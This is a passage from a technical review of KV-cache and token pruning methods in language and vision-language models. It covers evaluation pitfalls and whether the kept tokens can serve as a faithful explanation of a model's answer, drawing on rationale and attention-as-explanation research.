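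| Cache | AIME, correct | Of these, unsound | GPQA, correct | Of these, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| KIVI, 2 bits per number | 67.4% | 4.5% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% | 56.7% | 76.9% |
| LagKV | 36.3% | 48.3% | 57.9% | 90.2% |
| No long reasoning | 18.9% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 40.8% |

On GPQA, LagKV was as accurate as the full cache, but nine tenths of its correct answers came with unsound explanations. KIVI, which stores every token less precisely instead of deleting any, had almost the same AIME results as the full cache. This suggests that deleting tokens causes most of the damage, although KIVI's explanations also got worse on GPQA.

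The method probably exaggerates the problem, because the finished reasoning often already contains the answer. If the cache keeps that answer but loses the derivation, the model has to generate a new explanation to fit it. Ai and colleagues also compressed the cache during reasoning on the 2026 AIME problems. SnapKV reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 26.7%, but the judge found none of its correct answers unsound. This is weak evidence because there were so few correct answers, but it suggests that in ordinary use, an accuracy test would reveal much of the damage to mathematical reasoning.

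### Fewer false objects, fewer true ones

Pruning can reduce the number of objects a model hallucinates when describing a picture. *PruneHal* (2025) found that hallucination is more common when attention to the image is low, and prunes image entries in the KV cache to counter this.

But a description can also contain fewer errors simply because it mentions less. If a picture contains ten objects, a caption that names four and invents none has fewer errors than one that names eight and invents two, but it leaves out six of the objects. *AgilePruner* (2026) found this trade-off in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When a larger share of the tokens was selected by attention and a smaller share for variety, the captions contained fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones. A hallucination score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of what the description leaves out.

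### What a fair test contains

A fair test compares a method with simple alternatives at the same keep rate. Comparison with random selection shows whether the method's ranking helps at all. Evenly spaced tokens show whether the method does more than cover the whole input, and a downscaled image shows whether a coarser view would work better than dropping tokens. For text, StreamingLLM is a similarly simple baseline.

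A search can show how good a selection of image tokens could be, as the oracle does for text. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) built sets of image tokens one token at a time, each time adding the one that most helped the model answer a sample of generated questions about the picture. They then tested these sets on other questions. With 20% of the tokens, the best practical method kept 83.5% of the full model's performance, and the searched sets kept 96.2%. The second figure fell to 91.4% when they removed generated questions that resembled the test questions. About half or more of the practical method's loss therefore came from a poor choice of tokens. The search takes about half an hour of GPU time per picture, so it is useful only for judging other methods.

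A run without the input shows how much of a score the model can get by guessing or from what it learned in training. VTW's results give some idea of this, because the method removes all image tokens after about 4 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers to keep an average of 11.1% of them across layers. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it still scored 65.7 on ScienceQA, against 68.2 for the full model, but only 1.4 on OCRBench, against 30.2. ScienceQA is evidently a poor test of whether pruning preserves the image's content.

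Evaluations should give results for each task separately, with the worst result stated as clearly as the average. They should also include the number of correct answers that become wrong after tokens are dropped. The tasks should include reading small text, locating objects, following several instructions at once and writing long answers, because short general questions can miss losses in all of these.

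Tests need to cover several keep rates because the ranking of methods can change between them. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SparseVLM did better than DivPrune when a third or two ninths of the tokens remained, but DivPrune did better when only a ninth remained. System prompt leakage was worst at intermediate compression, so testing only the mildest and harshest settings could miss it.

Finally, the test should measure time, because the same number of remaining tokens can require very different amounts of computation, as in the comparison of STAR with FastV. Peng and colleagues timed InternVL3-8B on the whole MME test. With 88.9% of the image tokens removed, DivPrune cut the prefill time from 320 to 185 seconds and the total time from 761 to 469 seconds, so the model ran only 1.6 times as fast with a ninth of the image tokens. With random selection before the language model, the total time was 491 seconds.

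## What can a person learn by reading the tokens that were kept?

If a model answers from 1,024 tokens instead of 100,000, a person can read those tokens too. Shi and colleagues count this among GemFilter's advantages, because anyone can print the selected text and review it before the second pass. SnapKV and H2O keep a separate list of tokens for every head in every layer. By Shi and colleagues' count, that makes 1,024 lists in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers × 32 heads), or about a million entries if each list has 1,024 tokens.

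A single list is easier to read, but only if it is short. FastKV also passes one set of tokens to its upper layers, but at 20% of a 128K-token prompt, that set is about 26,000 tokens, which few people would check. Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with their hidden-sentence example, but they did not test whether reading the kept text helps people judge the model's answers.

### What the kept text rules out

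In two-pass selection, the second run reads only the kept words. If the kept part of the company report doesn't mention the Lyon plant, the second run must have answered the question about the plant by guessing or from its training, not from the report. The kept text therefore shows everything in the input that the second run could have used, but it doesn't show which of those words mattered or how the model combined them.

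Well before GemFilter, researchers studied this kind of selection in text classifiers and called the selected words a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes plausible rationales, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which influenced the prediction. It treats a system as inherently faithful if one part selects words and a separate part makes the prediction from those words alone.

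Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the selector, the part of the system that chooses which words to keep, has read the whole text and may already have made the decision. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which the selector keeps the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one, so the predictor only has to count words. Jacovi and Goldberg found possible signs of this kind of signal in trained systems. On film reviews, they could guess a system's verdict from the positions of the selected words alone in 54% to 69% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used the signal.

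GemFilter is less exposed to this problem. It always keeps the same number of tokens and renumbers them, so neither their count nor their original positions can carry a hidden message. Its selection step also was not trained to pass on a verdict. But the selection can still favour one side. Suppose the report gives 2019 as the year the plant closed, and a later correction gives 2020. If layer 13 ranks only the first passage highly, the second run will answer "2019", and nothing in the kept text will show that the report also gives another year.

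Jacovi and Goldberg describe a subtler failure called the dominant selector. In their made-up example, a review describes a film about the history of Iran as interesting but disappointingly short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would also classify the review as negative, and a reader would see a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the selector's classification.

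### Kept tokens can carry dropped text

With in-pass pruning, the model could have used information from tokens that were dropped. In FastKV, a printout of the kept tokens shows the original word at each position, but the upper layers receive hidden states that already contain information gathered from the rest of the prompt over 15 of the model's 32 layers.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by estimating how strongly each input word affects each hidden state. A position's own word contributed a smaller share with every layer but usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby words. The printed word is therefore a reasonable label for a hidden state but doesn't fully describe it. In models like Llama, unlike in BERT, the causal mask limits this mixing to earlier text.

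Restarting the model solves this problem for text but not for images, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. A picture with the dropped patches blacked out can therefore leave out information that is still available to the model.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues test a rationale by running the model again on altered inputs. Let x be the whole text, r the rationale, and m the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then:

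comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A comprehensive rationale contains the words the answer depends on, so removing it should make the answer much less likely. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop in probability, and it should be high. A sufficient rationale supports the answer on its own, so sufficiency, the drop when the model sees only the rationale, should be close to zero. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 with the whole text, 0.85 with the rationale alone and 0.30 without the rationale, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60.

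The table gives results for one type of classifier, averaged over rationales containing 1% to 50% of the text. LIME estimates each word's importance from the effects of many small changes to the input.

| Words ranked by | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Checking claims, comprehensiveness | Checking claims, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
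| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Ranking tokens by attention worked much better than a random order on film reviews, but no better when the task was to check claims against a text. Attention rankings also agreed best with the words that people had marked in the film reviews, even though removing the tokens selected with LIME affected the prediction more. A selection can evidently look right to a reader without being what the model relied on most.

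Researchers still use both tests on current models. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the vectors of either the most important tokens or all the other tokens to zero, then measures how the answer's probability changes.

The tests are fair only if the compared rationales keep equal amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random scores got 0.132 on an existing version of the sufficiency test, while three gradient-based methods got less than 0.09 (higher is better). The random scores kept about 80 words per review and the gradient methods only about 20. When Huang and Chan made the amounts equal, most methods did better than random, but mainly when more than half of the text remained. GemFilter keeps far less than half, but this result doesn't directly apply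 to it because Huang and Chan dropped words at random, with probabilities based on the words' scores, instead of keeping the top-ranked ones.

Deleting words also leaves text that a person wouldn't write, so a model may answer wrongly because the grammar is broken rather than because content is missing. Blocking attention can similarly disrupt a model without depriving it of information.

### Is attention an explanation?

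GemFilter uses attention to choose which text to keep, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the predictions.

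Jain and Wallace found that attention weights didn't reliably agree with gradients, and that changing the weights didn't reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, including "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

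Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this gave the experimenters too much freedom. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention separately for each text, whereas a real network computes it with weights learned along with the rest of its parameters. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing equal attention on every word lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

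Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the attention differed less than in the earlier experiment. To compare the two kinds of attention, they used each to weight the words for a simpler model that couldn't use context. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 with the ordinary attention and 0.700 with the alternative, so the ordinary attention contained useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

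Brunner and colleagues proved that transformers have a similar ambiguity, in which infinitely many sets of attention scores generally give the same output if the text is long enough. For instance, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the scores (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2. This can happen whenever a text has at least two more tokens than there are numbers in each of a head's value vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B these vectors have 128 numbers, so it can happen in any prompt of 130 tokens or more.

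Much of this dispute doesn't affect two-pass selection. Words with low scores in an attention map still reach the model, but GemFilter removes them. The text it keeps is therefore better evidence of what the model could have used than a map of the same scores would be. But the point about several possible explanations still applies. If two passages give the year and GemFilter keeps one, the model might have answered just as well from the other.

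### Context attribution

Context attribution starts from a finished answer and estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. Most methods remove parts of the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier removals to choose what to remove next, which reduces the number of model runs by up to 30%. Their method needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it also works with some commercial models whose attention scores aren't public.

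Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a method called AT2 to predict the effects of such removals from attention. The score of a sentence s is

score(s) = Σ θ(ℓ, h) · A(ℓ, h, s)

where A is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the sentence while the model writes the answer, and θ is a learned weight for that head. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from dozens of removals.

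Weighting all heads equally worked much worse, especially in Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in its answer, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to unrelated words. GemFilter adds up the heads of its filter layer without weighting them, so irrelevant heads can affect which text it keeps. AT2 needs the finished answer, so it can't simply replace this step.

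When a model reasons before it answers, part of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning the model has written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence. In all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, tracing it predicted the effects of removing text better than attributing the answer directly to the prompt.

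None of this shows very well whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. If a model learned in training that the Lyon plant closed in 2019, removing the sentence from the report barely changes the answer, so the sentence gets a low score even though it supports the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models further on some of the texts they would later see in prompts. The ranking of the passages changed considerably. They also tried to tell from the scores whether a passage came from the training texts, but the best method was right only 52% of the time, with chance at 50%. This second test is less convincing because a model can still use a passage in the prompt that it has seen in training.

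Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. So if a kept sentence states the answer, the model probably used it, but a reader can't be sure in any individual case. The classifiers also did worse when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage.

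### A missing "not"

Suppose the company report contains the sentence "It is not the case that the Lyon plant closed in 2019, as some newspapers reported." Several pages later, the report says that the plant employs 400 people. The question is "Did the Lyon plant close in 2019?"

Suppose "not" scores 1 and the words on either side score 0. GemFilter averages each word's score with its neighbours' scores, which gives "not" 0.33. "2019" scores 9, the word before it 4 and the comma after it 1, so its average is 4.67. If the cutoff is 3.5, GemFilter keeps "the Lyon plant closed in 2019" but drops "not", which is too far from the high-scoring words for the averaging to help. It also drops the sentence about the 400 employees, so the second run answers "Yes".

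| What the model reads (invented example) | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Kept tokens only | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Report without the kept tokens | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The same number of random tokens | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Whole sentences around the kept tokens | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A person who reads only the kept text will find that it supports the answer perfectly, but reading the full report reveals the error. For the full report's answer, "No", sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.08 = 0.85, so the kept text is far from sufficient. Comprehensiveness is only 0.93 − 0.88 = 0.05, because the sentence about the employees still supports "No" after the kept words are removed.

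These scores have to be calculated for the answer from the full report. For "Yes", sufficiency would be 0.07 − 0.92 = −0.85. Lower values usually mean a better rationale, so a reader could mistake −0.85 for an excellent result.

The last row of the table shows the easiest check, which is to complete the sentences. This adds only a few words but reverses the answer. Asking the opposite question can also help. For "Is the Lyon plant still open?", GemFilter might keep the sentence about the employees and answer "Yes", which would contradict the first answer.

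With FastKV, the same printout could mislead in the opposite way. By layer 15, the hidden state at "closed" may already encode the negation. The model would then correctly answer "No", even though the printout read "the Lyon plant closed in 2019". If the model were rerun on only the printed words, it would answer "Yes", which would show that the kept tokens' hidden states had contained information missing from the words themselves.

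Similar problems occur in real texts. One of the film reviews that Huang and Chan used includes the phrase "very little positive". The model correctly judged the review to be negative, but several attribution methods ranked "positive" among the most important words and tended to miss "very little".

### Four checks

Anyone who wants to rely on kept text can test it in four ways:

1. Run the model on the kept text alone and on the full text, and compare the answers. GemFilter's answer already comes from the kept text, so only the full run is new.
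2. Delete the kept text from the full text and run the model on the rest. If the answer stays the same, the model may have found it elsewhere in the text or known it from training. Running the model with no text at all helps to tell these apart.
3. Ask a different question about the same text and select again. Apart from the instructions and a few tokens that the method always keeps, the selection should change.
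4. Run the model on a random selection of the same size. The random pieces should be about as long as the kept ones, since a model can make little sense of isolated words, whatever they are.

The third check resembles the experiment in which Kang and colleagues swapped questions about images. DASH would fail it whenever the document comes before the question. Repeating the selection at a neighbouring layer is also useful, because McDanel and colleagues found sharp drops between layers, so the printout may depend on the choice of layer.

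Across many questions, Trinh and colleagues turn the first two checks into shares of the benefit that the text provides:

utility = (accuracy with kept text − accuracy with no text) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no text)

removal impact = (accuracy with full text − accuracy without kept text) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no text)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no text, 80% with the full text, 76% with only the kept text, and 70% with the kept text removed. Utility is then 0.9 and removal impact is 0.25. The kept text is nearly enough by itself, but the rest of the document contains much of the same information. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-32B. Of six passages, the three that one attribution method ranked highest recovered the full benefit of the context, but removing them eliminated only 44% of that benefit.

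The checks use up some of the computation that GemFilter saves. Selection takes about 0.41 of an ordinary prefill in Llama 3.1 8B. Checking an answer adds two runs on nearly the full text and one more selection, or about 2.4 prefills. Checking one answer in 20 would add about 0.12 prefills per answer, for an average of 0.53, or roughly half an ordinary prefill.

### Using the kept text in an audit

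Kept text is most useful for finding omissions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who disputes a decision by pointing to something the model wrongly ignored. With two-pass selection, it is easy to show that the model ignored a passage, because a passage that isn't in the kept text can't have reached the second run. Developers can also tell whether an error came from the selection or from how the second run read the kept text. In the Lyon example, the model read its fragment correctly, so keeping whole sentences would help, but a better prompt for the second run would not.

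A detail's absence from the kept text is much weaker evidence that it played no role. Suppose a company uses GemFilter to assess job applications, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's age matters. The age may be missing from the kept text of every application and still have influenced the first 13 layers, which process the whole application and select what the second run receives. The auditor would have to change the age in the original application, repeat both runs, and check whether the selection or the verdict changes, which would show that the age mattered.

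Jacovi and Goldberg recommend reversing the usual order, so that the model first decides from the full text and then selects evidence for its decision. A final run checks that this evidence leads to the same decision. The selected text is then easier to interpret, because it only has to support a decision the model has already made. But processing the full text first gives up the savings in prefill.

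People may also trust a short excerpt more than they should. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) studied the effect of attention maps on people's trust in a model and reliance on it. It concluded that the maps don't work as explanations, even on tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. Kept text is easier to read than a map, but in the Lyon example that makes the error more convincing, so an auditor should always read the kept words next to the original sentences.
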